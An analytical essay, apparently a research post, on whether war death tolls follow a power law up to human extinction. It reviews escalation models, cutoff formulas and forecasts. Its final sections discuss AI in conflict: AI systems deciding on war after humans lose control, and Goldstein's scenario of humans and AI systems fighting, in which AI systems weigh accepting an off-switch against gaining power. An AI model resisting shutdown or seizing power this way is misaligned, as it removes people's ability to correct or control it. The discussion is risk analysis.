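The multiplier of 20 is also a judgement rather than an estimate. Unlike the civil-war simulation, the interstate models have adjustable parts, so they can match a curve without being right about its cause. Borrowing the factors from civil wars adds another risk. The 97 interstate factors look like a random sample from the civil-war pool, but a sample of that size would not reveal moderate differences. The finding that large interstate wars do not cool has the same limitation.

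Clauset and colleagues say escalation is both necessary and sufficient to explain large wars. For interstate wars, they infer that it is necessary from the failure of Model 1, which assumes that long wars start on the same scale as wars that end within a year. But states in a six-year war may field much larger forces from the beginning. If so, Model 1 underestimates how large a war can get without escalation. Yearly death tolls for the older wars would show whether it does.

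Yearly figures are coarse for interstate wars, about half of which have lasted no more than two years. A two-year war has only one escalation factor, and a crisis that grew from a border clash to a full invasion in eight weeks would appear in the data as a war that was large from the start. The yearly series also stop in 2008, before a period with much more fighting between states. PRIO counted eight interstate conflicts in 2025, twice as many as the year before and the most since 1946.

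### Wars that spread like avalanches

Escalation factors measure how much the fighting grew but don't explain why. One reason could be that wars draw in more states. In *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003), Cederman built a simulation based on this idea, which he took from the physics of sandpiles.

When sand trickles onto a pile, the slope steepens until a grain sets off a slide. Most slides are small, but a few carry away much of the pile. In computer models, the sizes of the slides follow a power law. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, because the pile keeps returning to the verge of a slide without anyone adjusting it. In Cederman's simulation, technological advances correspond to the falling sand and wars to the slides. A late manuscript of the paper, *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles* (Cederman, posted online in 2010), sets out the rules and results, though some of its numbers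 may differ from the published ones.

In the simulation, about 200 states share a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each period, every state divides its forces among its borders, half evenly and half in proportion to the strength of each neighbour. A state that fights on one border therefore has less to defend the others. States return any attack, but normally consider starting one in only 1% of periods. They then attack if they have roughly three times their neighbour's forces at the border. The winner of a battle takes the territory, and a state that loses its capital collapses. Conquered provinces pay taxes, but the amount falls with distance from the capital, to about 10% for the most remote.

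Cederman had to add two mechanisms to these rules to produce a power law. The first is steady technological change, which lets states collect taxes and use force farther and farther from their capitals. This keeps upsetting the balance of power between neighbours. The second is what he calls contextual activation. When neighbours go to war, a state goes on alert and considers an attack in every period instead of one in a hundred. A conquest that weakens one state and strengthens another can then set off a chain of further attacks.

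When Cederman's simulation included both improving technology and contextual activation, the largest wars were more than 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The median tail exponent over 15 runs was 0.55, while the same method gave 0.41 for real interstate wars between 1820 and 1997. When Cederman stopped technology from improving, the largest wars were only about 25 times the size of the smallest, and the power law disappeared. The fit to a power law was even worse without contextual activation.

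Cederman had to tune his model considerably to produce the power law, because he needed a world that "simmers" without "boiling over" into constant warfare. In one test, he made states attack with a smaller advantage and then had to slow technological change to keep conflicts from merging into a single giant one. He concedes that the model does not fully qualify as self-organised criticality, which should not need such adjustments.

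In Cederman's simulation, war sizes follow a power law only in a middle range of conditions. If too little upsets the balance of power, all the wars are small. If states are too ready to attack and can reach each other too easily, one war can involve every state. A continuous range of sizes needs something that spreads conflict and something that slows it, and in the simulation distance accounts for much of the slowing. Weapons that work at any range would weaken this effect, and distance might not slow conflict at all among actors without territory, such as firms or AI systems.

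The simulation shows that such a process can produce Richardson's law, but not that it did so in real wars. It leaves out civil wars and alliances, even though alliances spread real wars more strongly than shared borders do. It also measures war size by resources lost instead of people killed. Cederman judged the power law by the straight-line test, which is weak evidence.

An earlier version of the model, described in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman 2001), suggests how technology might change the exponent. It used a different source of disruption, a military innovation that spread from state to state and lowered the advantage each state needed before it would attack. The exponent was 0.75 when the innovation lowered this threshold by 5%, and 0.41 when it lowered it by 15%. With that change, the share of wars reaching a given size that go on to become a hundred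 times larger rises from about 3% to 15%. The more disruptive technology made the largest wars much more common, though the curve kept its shape up to the limits of the grid.

Something similar may have happened in Europe. Cederman (2008), in *Toward a non-equilibrium approach to political violence*, fitted separate lines to great-power wars before and after the French Revolution of 1789. The exponent fell from 0.69 to 0.39, which would raise the share of wars that grow a hundredfold from about 4% to 17%. He suggests that nationalism explains the drop because it made states better at mobilising people and resources and more willing to take risks, and did so at different speeds in different countries. Cederman again fitted straight lines, so the exact values deserve little weight. If the shift is real, a change in how states fought altered the exponent.

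Lee, Daniels and colleagues (2019) grouped about 100,000 reports of armed conflict in Africa over 20 years into what they call conflict avalanches. Duration, geographical extent and deaths increased together in consistent proportions. Their model reproduces this pattern by letting conflict spread to new places and grow in the places it has already reached. The same could be true of wars between states, where yearly deaths rise both when new countries join and when the existing combatants fight harder. Other models produce a heavy tail by having armed groups merge and split. Moussa and Johnson (2026) apply this theory in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*.

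### The escalation model

A much simpler model shows how escalation and the ending of wars could together set the tail exponent. Suppose fighting doubled every year in every war, and 31% of wars ended each year before the next doubling. Then 69% of wars would reach twice their starting intensity, 48% four times, and 33% eight times. Because the same share of the remaining wars ends before each doubling, the peak intensities would follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.53.

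Real wars do not double on schedule, so the escalation model lets intensity wander. It has three quantities:

- μ, the drift, is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of intensity. It is zero if rises and falls are symmetric.
- v, the variance rate, measures how widely those yearly changes vary.
- δ is the rate at which wars end. A rate of 0.5 a year means that the average war lasts two years.

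To find the exponent, imagine a long period in which new wars begin as fast as old ones end. Let y be the natural logarithm of a war's intensity divided by its starting intensity, and let f(y) be the density of ongoing wars at each level of y. Above the starting level, only three things change this density. Drift changes it at the rate −μf′, random spreading at the rate (v/2)f″, and endings at the rate −δf. In a steady state these add up to zero:

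(v/2)f″ − μf′ − δf = 0

Now try a density that falls exponentially, f(y) = Ce^(−ay), where C is a constant. Its first derivative is −a times f and its second derivative is a² times f. Substituting these and dividing by f gives

(v/2)a² + μa − δ = 0

This equation has one positive and one negative root. Above the starting level the density must fall as y rises, so the positive root is the right one:

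a = (−μ + √(μ² + 2vδ)) / v

A war's chance of ending does not depend on its intensity, so the wars that end have the same distribution of intensities as those still going on. Since y is the logarithm of the intensity ratio, e^(−ay) is that ratio raised to the power −a. The probability that a war ends at an intensity of at least x is therefore proportional to x^(−a), which is Richardson's formula applied to intensity.

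The mathematician William Reed used this kind of reasoning in the early 2000s to explain why incomes and city sizes have power-law tails. The application to war here is illustrative, and the numbers that follow are rough calculations rather than estimates from a fitted model.

Without drift, the formula reduces to a = √(2δ/v). An exponent of 0.53 then requires δ/v to be 0.53²/2, or about 0.14. Over the life of an average war, the variance of the logarithm of intensity grows to 1/0.14, or about 7, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.7. The final intensity of such a war would typically differ from its starting intensity by a factor of about 14, in either direction.

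The yearly data allow a check on whether this is realistic. Interstate wars since 1946 have lasted 2.1 years on average, which makes δ about 0.48. The variance rate follows from the curve that Clauset and colleagues fitted to civil-war escalation factors. In the 56% of years with a change, the square of the logarithm of λ averages about 1.65 on that curve. Including the years without change lowers the average to about 0.93. The interstate models change this figure in different ways:

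| Escalation in each year | Variance rate v | Implied exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| One factor (Model 2) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Two separate factors (Model 3, main text) | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Three separate factors | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| One factor squared (Model 3, appendix) | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Needed for the observed exponent | 3.4 | 0.53 |

The ordering agrees with the simulations, in which Model 2 produced too few of the largest wars and Model 3 did better. But taken at face value, the table implies that the variance of yearly changes is more than three times as high in interstate wars as in civil wars. Some of that gap is probably an artefact. Removing the spurious years of no change would nearly double the variance rate. First-year death tolls also vary widely, but the escalation model starts every war at the same intensity. A wide spread of starting intensities would make the observed curve flatter than escalation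 alone could.

### Where the simple model could fail

The assumption that the drift, μ, stays constant matters most for the largest wars. In civil wars, the tendency to cool strengthens roughly in proportion to the logarithm of yearly deaths. If interstate wars did the same, the escalation model would no longer give a power law. Its tail would bend downward like a lognormal's, because larger wars would have a stronger tendency to cool. The dispute over which curve fits the war data is therefore partly about whether huge interstate wars lose momentum. Clauset and colleagues see no sign that they do, but they have only 97 escalation factors, very few of them from huge wars.

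The ending rate may not be constant either. Clauset and colleagues fitted a curve to the durations of civil wars. On that curve, a war's chance of ending is about 43% a year at first and only about 9% a year once it has lasted five years or more. A falling rate gives the wars that continue more time to escalate, which should make the tail of the size distribution heavier. It would also help explain why some civil wars become large despite their tendency to de-escalate.

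In the escalation model, longer wars mean a lower δ and therefore a smaller exponent. One of the simulations fits this prediction poorly. When Clauset and colleagues gave interstate wars the longer durations of civil wars, the simulated wars became larger overall, but the researchers judged that the shape of the tail did not change. A list of 95 wars may be too short to show the difference. δ may also have less influence on the exponent than the formula implies.

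The model also assumes that each year's change is independent of the last. In the civil wars, the first escalation factor averaged 1.25 and the second 0.85, so wars tended to escalate at first and then partly subside. This pattern is mild compared with the overall variation, but it suggests that the early part of a war differs from the rest, which would matter for conflicts that end quickly.

Finally, the derivation describes the intensity of fighting when a war ends, while war size means total deaths. A war that kills a million people in its third year and then dwindles to a few skirmishes has a low final intensity but an enormous size. The exponent is still a reasonable guide to the largest wars. This is because peak intensity has the same exponent as final intensity in this model, and the worst years account for most of the deaths in a war that has escalated a great deal. The formula is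 less useful for ordinary wars, since deaths in the early years make up much of the total.

If AI changed how conflicts unfold, these quantities would change. Faster fighting could alter v, and cheaper fighting could alter μ. War sizes would still follow a power law as long as the new values were the same at every level of intensity. But the values cannot stay constant as intensity keeps rising, because the equation places no limit on yearly deaths and would eventually imply more deaths than there are people alive.

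## Does the curve continue up to human extinction?

The curve must bend or stop somewhere between the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War and the world's population of about eight billion, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. If it stayed straight up to that limit, Clauset's fit would imply the figures below. The intervals assume that wars above his threshold of 7,061 battle deaths keep starting about once every three and a half years.

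| Battle deaths, at least | Share of wars above the threshold | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 1.6% | 220 years |
| 1 billion | 0.19% | 1,900 years |
| 8 billion | 0.06% | 5,700 years |

Clauset's own forecast for a war with a billion battle deaths is similar. Nautilus reports a median wait of 1,339 years, with a range from about 400 to 11,000. The range more likely describes uncertainty about the rate of such wars than the odds of the war itself, because a steady random process with that median would produce the war within 400 years about one time in five. The magazine, however, presents the range as the odds.

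Suppose the curve held up to eight billion deaths and no war could be larger. About one war in 700 would then kill at least 800 million people, 48 times as many as the Second World War did. Wars of that size would account for about two-thirds of all expected deaths.

### Hard and soft cutoffs

The power law must bend or stop at some cutoff, because a disaster cannot kill more people than exist. Hanson describes two forms this cutoff could take. He separates the number of people a disaster kills, D, from its strength, S, which is the death toll the power law would give if the population were unlimited. T is the population just before the disaster.

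With a hard cutoff, the death toll equals the strength until everyone is dead:

D = min(S, T)

(The formula in the 2007 draft of his chapter has "max" where it should have "min".) This fits a disaster in which either many people survive or nobody does, because survival depends on the strength of the event and hardly at all on who or where a person is.

With a soft cutoff, people differ in how well they can resist, and the most resistant survive much stronger events:

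1/D = 1/S + 1/T

When an event's strength S is small compared with the total population T, the number of deaths D is almost equal to S, and the power law holds. When S equals T, half the population dies. When S is nine times T, a tenth of the population survives, and each further tenfold increase in strength leaves about a tenth as many survivors. To leave fewer than 100 people out of eight billion, an event would have to be about 80 million times as strong as one just strong enough to kill everyone under the hard cutoff. Hanson suggests that people's resistance could vary with distance, stockpiled wealth, health, intelligence and military strength.

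He estimates the annual odds for war using an exponent of 0.41. Under the hard cutoff, the chance of an event that kills everyone is roughly 1 in 1,000 each year. Under the soft one, it is less than 1 in 3 million. He puts the chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 survivors at 1 in 500,000. He assumes humanity would then die out, since groups of about seventy people seem to have been enough to colonise Polynesia and the Americas. These numbers are rough. Starting from his 1 in 1,000, the soft formula gives about 1 in 1.6 million for fewer than 100 survivors, rather than 1 in 500,000. The 1 in 1,000 also depends on the exponent, and Clauset's 0.53 would lower it to about 1 in 5,700.

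A third form of cutoff follows from the work of Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They wanted to know the average size of a war. A power law with an exponent below 1 has an infinite average, which is impossible when the population is finite. To get around this, they transformed each death toll Y with the formula

φ(Y) = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

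Here H is the most people a war could kill, which they set at the world's population of 7.2 billion, and L is the size of the smallest war in the analysis. For wars that kill a small share of humanity, φ(Y) is almost the same as Y. As Y approaches H, φ(Y) grows without limit, so they could fit an ordinary unbounded curve to the transformed sizes and then convert the result back into deaths.

That conversion amounts to a cutoff in which a share e^(−S/T) of the population survives. The same share would survive if S lethal blows fell at random among T people, with some landing on people already dead. An event with S equal to T would leave 37% of humanity alive, and one about 18 times as strong would leave 100 people.

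The table shows how much the results depend on which of the three cutoffs is used, given Clauset's exponent and a population of eight billion. For each cutoff, it gives the number of wars, out of a million above his threshold, that would reach each level of destruction. It treats his battle deaths as total deaths.

| Share of humanity killed, at least | Hard cutoff | Random blows | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
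| 10% | 2,100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 890 | 750 | 620 |
| 90% | 650 | 400 | 190 |
| 99% | 620 | 280 | 54 |
| 99.9% | 620 | 220 | 16 |
| All but 100 people | 620 | 130 | 0.04 |

The cutoffs barely differ for a war that kills a tenth of humanity, but the hard and soft cutoffs differ by a factor of about 15,000 at extinction. The Second World War killed less than 1% of the world's population in battle, so the record of interstate wars cannot show which cutoff is right.

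The choice of cutoff also affects how often near-total disasters would leave survivors. Under the hard cutoff, about 95% of the wars that killed at least nine-tenths of humanity would kill everyone, and extinction would account for nearly half of all expected deaths. Under the soft cutoff, almost every such war would leave many survivors. The hard cutoff complicates the argument that AI disasters would come in every size, because it would produce a cluster of extinctions even if conflicts escalated smoothly and no single AI-armed actor took over.

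For past wars, the soft cutoff seems closer to the truth. Stephen Clare, a researcher on great-power conflict, asks how the Second World War could have escalated until it killed every Australian farmer. Remote people have little military value, and armies have trouble reaching them. But the collapse of society could remove some of that protection, because people far from the fighting still depend on distant suppliers of food, fuel and medicine. In Hanson's example, only one in fifty survivors of the disaster also survives the collapse that follows. He finds a hint of this effect in earthquakes, whose exponent is about 1 for energy but 0.41 for deaths. The largest earthquakes therefore kill more people than their energy would suggest, though he cautions that collapse may not be the reason.

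A weapon that spread by itself or searched for survivors would bring war closer to the hard cutoff. Hanson's main proposal, well-stocked refuges, helps most under a soft cutoff, where the number of survivors could be just above or just below what humanity needs to recover.

### From odds per war to odds per century

All three cutoffs depend on the assumption that war sizes keep following a power law well beyond any war on record. Braumoeller made the same assumption in *Only the Dead*. By his estimate, a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 30 million, nearly twice the toll of the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching eight billion.

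Clauset's fit gives almost the same odds. Just over half the wars on his list reached his threshold, and 0.06% of those would reach eight billion deaths, or about 3.3 in every 10,000 wars. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Clauset and Braumoeller fitted the same kind of curve to Correlates of War data. By using two centuries of wars, Braumoeller also assumes that their sizes have followed one unchanging distribution. A reviewer on PRIO's website called his case for that assumption "weak and confused".

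He also calculated odds for the intensity of wars (battle deaths relative to the population of the countries fighting). *What's preventing the next world war?*, from his university's Mershon Center, puts the chance that a war will match the First World War in intensity at 2%, and the chance that it will surpass every international war of the past two centuries at about 1%. These odds are of little use for estimating the risk of extinction, because a war can kill much of a small country's population and barely affect the rest of the world. The war of 1864–70, for example, may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people.

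Clare and his co-author Rani Martin used the odds per war to calculate the odds for the rest of the century. If a war begins every two years, as in the past, about 38 will begin between 2023 and 2100. If each has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing eight billion battle deaths, the chance that at least one will do so is about 1.2%.

Clare's own estimate was just under 1%. He doubled the odds of extinction per war to allow for civilian deaths, then gave 65% weight to the view that war has become less likely since 1945. Doubling is reasonable if the largest wars resemble the Second World War, which killed about 73 million people by Cirillo and Taleb's count, more than four times its battle deaths. At that ratio, a war with 1.8 billion battle deaths would kill everyone, and under Clauset's fit such a war is a little over twice as likely as one with eight billion battle deaths. Five members of the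 forecasting group Samotsvety reviewed Clare's estimate and put the chance at 0.1%. They expected the power law to fail for the most extreme wars, because killing everyone in a war seems very hard.

Clare and Martin address this doubt by asking whether technology still limits the size of wars. They accept that it did in the nineteenth century, when no army could have threatened all of humanity. Nuclear missiles, biological weapons and autonomous systems have weakened that limit, and Clare and Martin see no strong reason why a war with AI commanders or autonomous weapons would have to stop short of extinction. They conclude that war deaths have no upper bound "at 5%, nor at 90%, nor at any point in between".

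This argument supports only part of the reasoning behind the 1.2% estimate. Weapons that can kill everyone make an extinction-level war possible, but the estimate also assumes that a war's chance of growing tenfold stays the same as it passes 100 million deaths, then a billion. Wars could stop growing for reasons other than limited technology. Arden Koehler of the careers charity 80,000 Hours objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once it had killed 90% of the population, and Clare and Martin conceded that some scepticism was justified. The objection is strongest for wars that depend on armies and functioning governments, and weaker for those involving a pathogen, which would keep spreading after the fighting had stopped.

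### How much weight does the power law deserve?

Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, defends a far lower figure. He first reached it using Correlates of War data for 1816 to 2014. For each year, he calculated combatant deaths as a share of the world's population and assumed that as many civilians died. He then fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years. The power law gave an annual extinction risk of 0.0122%. The median annual risk across the 100 best-fitting curves was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one extinction in about 16 trillion years.

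Grilo's power-law figure is close to Clare's estimate, which works out at 0.0124% a year. The match is partly a coincidence, because only Clare's figure allows for the decline of war. The main dispute is about how to combine curves that disagree. The mean of the same hundred curves is 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times the median.

Clare argued for some kind of mean. Probability theory supports an ordinary weighted mean, because if a forecaster thinks that one of several curves is correct, the overall probability is the average of the probabilities the curves give, weighted by how likely each curve is to be correct. The median ignores the size of the risk in the more alarming curves. Grilo objects that a single curve can determine the mean. When he added a thirty-fourth curve to the best thirty-three, the mean jumped from about 10⁻¹³ to 6 × 10⁻⁶.

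His objection is a good reason to give the curves different weights, since some of them are absurd. In his later analysis, one near the top of the range implied an extinction risk of 5% a year, which would have made it almost impossible for humanity to survive from 1400 to 2000. The power law is plausible, because it fits the war data and models of escalation explain how it could arise. If a forecaster gave it a weight of only 1% and assumed that every other curve implied no extinction risk, the annual risk would still be about 1 in 820,000. To get down to Grilo's median, the forecaster would have to put the chance that the power law holds all the way up to extinction at about one in two billion, which nothing in the war record justifies.

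Grilo also argues that the power law must fail because it makes the step from eight billion deaths to 80 billion, which is impossible, as likely as the step from 800 million to eight billion. However, a hard cutoff at the size of the world's population removes the impossible wars without making a war that kills eight billion people any less likely.

Clare has a stronger argument about what a high estimate of extinction risk implies for slightly smaller wars. In his curves, an annual extinction risk of 0.0122% goes with a 14.8% chance that a war that kills a tenth of humanity in a year will kill everyone. Clare found that figure high and acknowledged that his own estimate might be about ten times too large. Clauset's exponent with a hard cutoff implies a chance of about 30%, while the soft cutoff implies about 1 in 50,000. Much of the dispute about curves is therefore about cutoffs, and few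 people have firm intuitions about either.

Grilo's 2024 analysis used the Conflict Catalog, political scientist Peter Brecke's database of conflicts from 1400 to 2000, which includes civilian deaths. This time he fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. A fit to nearly half the years gave about the same risk as Clare's estimate. When he used only years in which conflict killed more than about 0.1% of humanity, the risk fell to roughly 0.001%, and a fit to the 32 deadliest years gave 9 × 10⁻¹². He concludes that the curve bends sharply downward and that forecasts should rely mostly on the deadliest years.

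The bend may come from how Grilo prepared the data. The Catalog misses many early conflicts, so he scaled up each year's deaths using Brecke's estimates of how complete the record is, which Brecke himself considered little better than wild guesses. The adjustment multiplies recorded deaths in the 1630s by more than eleven and makes the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 the deadliest period in the data, ahead of both World Wars. But historians are most likely to have missed small conflicts. Cirillo and Taleb think it implausible that historians overlooked many wars with a million or more dead in Europe, Asia or Africa, so the largest wars probably need the least correction.

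Counting by year is also a problem because, as Clare pointed out, the yearly totals in a long war are not independent. Most of Grilo's 32 deadliest years probably belong to the Thirty Years' War. Their death tolls are similar because they come from the same war, and similar values make the fitted curve drop steeply. A fit to those years shows how deaths varied within one seventeenth-century war, but it provides little evidence about how often a war grows to many times that size.

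Clare replies more broadly that past wars are the wrong guide because the process that produces them changes over time. He thinks the Second World War was so large partly because aircraft, bombs and machine guns had made wars more destructive and because states could by then fight on several continents at once. About a third of the Correlates of War record predates 1900. Grilo answers that defences improve along with weapons and that six centuries of new weapons produced no clear rise in the share of humanity that dies in conflict. He estimates that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy has fallen by 89% since 1962. But that estimate covers only nuclear arsenals, and weapons that copy themselves or choose their own targets could change the risk even if those arsenals kept shrinking.

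### Do the largest wars already fall below the line?

There would be less reason to extend the curve if it had started to bend within the range of recorded wars. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky, in *Power Laws, Scaling, and Fractals*, claim that it has. When they plotted all the wars in the Correlates of War data, the largest fell below the straight line that the others follow. They then fitted a separate line to the deadliest tenth and found an exponent of 0.55 for the 13 international wars in this group, 1.09 for the 11 civil wars, and 0.74 for both together.

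They offer two explanations. One is what they call the democratisation of war. As a war drags on, it draws in more of the population, and people who want it to end gain influence over the government. Their example is Germany between 1916 and 1918, with its strikes, sabotage, food shortages and naval mutiny. The other is that the international system has only so many states, possible alliances and weapons, and governments can manage only so many fronts at once.

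Both brakes are plausible, but the exponents show little sign of them in interstate war. The exponent for the largest international wars is 0.55, almost the same as the 0.53 Clauset found for all interstate wars above his threshold. If the curve were bending downward, it should be steeper among the very largest wars. The plots seem to bend because they start at 1,000 deaths, where Clauset found that the curve is flatter. The frequency of civil wars does fall faster as size increases, which agrees with Clauset and colleagues' finding that very large civil wars tend to de-escalate. Mixing the two kinds of war makes the whole record appear to bend.

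Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky also use their lines to estimate the largest possible wars. They extend each line to the size that only one war in the sample would reach, which is about 2.3 million deaths for civil wars and about 18.6 million for international wars, slightly more than in the Second World War. These sizes are not maximums, because the same power law would produce larger wars over a period longer than the two centuries in the sample.

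Cirillo and Taleb show that the largest wars on record are a poor guide to the largest possible ones. Their list has 565 conflicts since the first century, with death tolls scaled up to today's population. For conflicts that would kill at least 145,000 people today, the average recorded toll is about 18 million, but their fitted curve implies a true average, which they call the shadow mean, of about 37 million. The shadow mean is higher because the worst wars the curve allows are so rare that two thousand years of history probably contains none of them.

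The gap is wider for interstate wars. The 51 wars above Clauset's threshold killed an average of 600,000 to 800,000 people each, while his curve, if capped at eight billion deaths, implies an average of about 5.6 million. But a shadow mean is only as reliable as the curve used to calculate it. Cirillo and Taleb assume that the heavy tail continues up to their upper limit, so their result is not evidence that it does.

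### What more data could settle

The 97 escalation factors of Clauset and colleagues don't settle whether large interstate wars tend to de-escalate, but better records could. Monthly death tolls from both World Wars would add many observations at the highest levels of fighting. If deaths tended to fall after passing a certain level, as they do in civil wars, the power law would probably fail before it reached a billion deaths. If they didn't, extending the curve by another factor of ten would be easier to defend. Checking Grilo's bend would be even simpler, requiring one death toll per war instead of one per year, and separate corrections for large and small conflicts.

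War records can't show which cutoff is correct. The deadliest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's list, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of humanity by their figures, and the three cutoffs are still close together at that level. Cirillo and Taleb also warn that estimates for ancient China can be badly wrong, because a drop in the census may only mean that fewer officials were left to count people. Evidence about the cutoff would have to come from research on how much people differ in their ability to survive, such as studies of food supply after a nuclear war or of how epidemics spread to remote communities. Countries that lost much of their population in a war, such as Paraguay, offer some guidance, but their survivors could still trade with an intact outside world.

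Waiting will not help determine the risk of extinction either. An annual risk of 0.0122% would give humanity a 93% chance of surviving 600 years, and an annual risk of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ would make survival practically certain. Six centuries of survival therefore hardly favours one estimate over the other, even though they differ by a factor of about two billion.

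## Would AI-armed actors escalate and settle as states do?

Human leaders produced the curve of past war sizes by choosing when to attack, how far to escalate and when to make peace. Leaders could keep making these choices but rely on AI for intelligence, planning and weapons. Alternatively, AI systems could decide when to fight, either because a government gave them that authority or because people lost control of them.

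An AI that only advises officials can end up making the decisions in practice without anyone choosing this. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that officials may come to carry out an AI adviser's proposals with little thought. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). AI could still shape the assessments and options that those humans see.

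### War as failed bargaining

War destroys lives and property, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing in advance on roughly the result they expect from fighting. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that, under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to war. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they sometimes fail to reach it.

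The philosopher Simon Goldstein gives a numerical example in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20% of the resources. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

Private information can eliminate this range. Each side knows more than its rival about its own forces and has reason to exaggerate them. If A and B each believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each expects 0.64 from war, and no division of 1 can give both that much. When war destroys a fifth of the resources, it becomes possible once the two estimates add up to more than 125%. If war destroyed half, they would have to add up to more than 200%, which is impossible, so disagreement about who would win could not start a war by itself.

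War can also break out when both sides agree about the odds but cannot commit to a deal. Suppose the resources yield 1 a year for ten years, and A's chance of winning is 50% today but will fall to 10% next year. By fighting now, A expects half of the 8 that would survive the war, or 4. B could give A all of this year's yield to prevent an attack. But next year B could expect to gain 6.48 by fighting, which is 90% of the 7.2 that would survive a war then, so it would have no reason to leave A more than 2.52 of the remaining 9. A would therefore get at most 3.52 from a deal, less than the 4 it expects from attacking now. Splitting the yield equally for all ten years would give each side 5, but A could not hold B to that promise once B was stronger.

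Whether A attacks depends on the size of the shift. If A's chance were going to fall to 20% instead, B could credibly offer 4.24 and A would have no reason to attack. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which explains that gradual power shifts are less dangerous than sudden ones because the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain as long as each step is small.

A third possible cause is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a holy site. Fearon gives this less weight, because rivals can usually offer side payments or draw lots. A lottery also needs commitment, since the loser could reject the result and fight.

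The cause of a war should affect its size as well as its likelihood. Battles can settle a disagreement about strength but not a commitment problem, and Clauset and colleagues suspect this is why past wars did not tend to subside. If AI eased such disagreements but made promises harder to keep, there might be fewer wars, but they could last longer. In the escalation model, halving the rate at which wars end, δ, would lower the exponent from 0.53 to 0.37. Of the wars that reach any given size, about 18% would then grow a hundredfold, up from about 9%.

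Bargaining theory is also compatible with Richardson's claim that wars begin at random. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In his view, whether a particular crisis ends in war depends on details so unpredictable that explaining one war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. His argument does not depend on the parties being human.

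### How AI could help rivals settle

A government might be able to copy an AI system and let a rival examine the copy, which it cannot do with a president. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) studies conflict between AGIs, meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes how such systems could use copies to overcome private information. Each side's copy would inspect the other's and report only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. A state whose advantage came from a secret weapon could then prove, without revealing the weapon, that it would probably win a war.

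Copies could help with commitment too, by letting each side see which promises the other's system would keep. Two AGIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) analyses an idealised version of such bargaining, in which AI systems base their decisions on each other's inner workings.

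Human leaders could use some of these methods. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests AI arms inspectors that confirm a few essential facts without revealing much else, and AI arbiters with the power to enforce a treaty. He thinks the world is a long way from trusting an AI to arbitrate, and he expects the dangers of rapid AI progress to arrive before the remedies.

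All these proposals depend on predicting what an AI system will do. Nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). An inspector could examine every number inside a rival's system and still not know whether it would keep a ceasefire.

Rivals also will not always want to disclose what they know. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that as AI systems become more capable, their incentives to keep secrets will limit the exchange of information more than technical difficulties do.

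More information does not always make bargaining gentler, either. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied how much AI agents knew about each other's position when buying and selling. With the least information, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making deal in 8 of 90 negotiations, and with full information it never did. But full information also led to more final offers. In one set of negotiations between copies of the same model, agents made final offers in 17 of 30 cases with full information and 5 of 30 with coarse information. In 13 of those 17 cases, the final offer demanded more than the agent's previous proposal. Commercial haggling is very different from war, but the result gives some reason to doubt that openness alone would produce agreement.

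### How rapid progress could prevent a settlement

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two dangers in a period when AI automates research and military technology changes very quickly. In "fundamental instability", there is no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in keeping. In "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists but leaders do not find it, perhaps because they misjudge their position or hold out for terms they wrongly consider fair.

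His main example of instability is a commitment problem. States keep many promises because they will deal with each other again and can punish cheating. A state that expected to become too powerful to punish would have less reason to keep its word, and its rivals might attack before that happened. Rapid progress also makes secrets more valuable. A state may be unable to demonstrate a new weapon on a small scale without helping rivals copy or counter it, so those rivals may go on believing they could win.

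Some of his concerns apply only to humans. Leaders under stress may misunderstand technologies that did not exist a year earlier. National pride may rule out compromises that would leave everyone safer. A dictator who expects AI to replace human support may worry less about an unpopular war. As a rough starting point, he suggests that rapid AI progress might be equally likely to multiply the risk of nuclear war by ten or to divide it by ten. The average of those two outcomes is about five times today's risk.

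Goldstein considers wars between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He expects serious disagreement about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure, such a war has never happened, and people may assume that AI systems will always obey. He also points out that some of the most obvious bargains would shift power. The AI systems would be weaker in every later dispute if they accepted an off-switch, and stronger if humans let them improve themselves.

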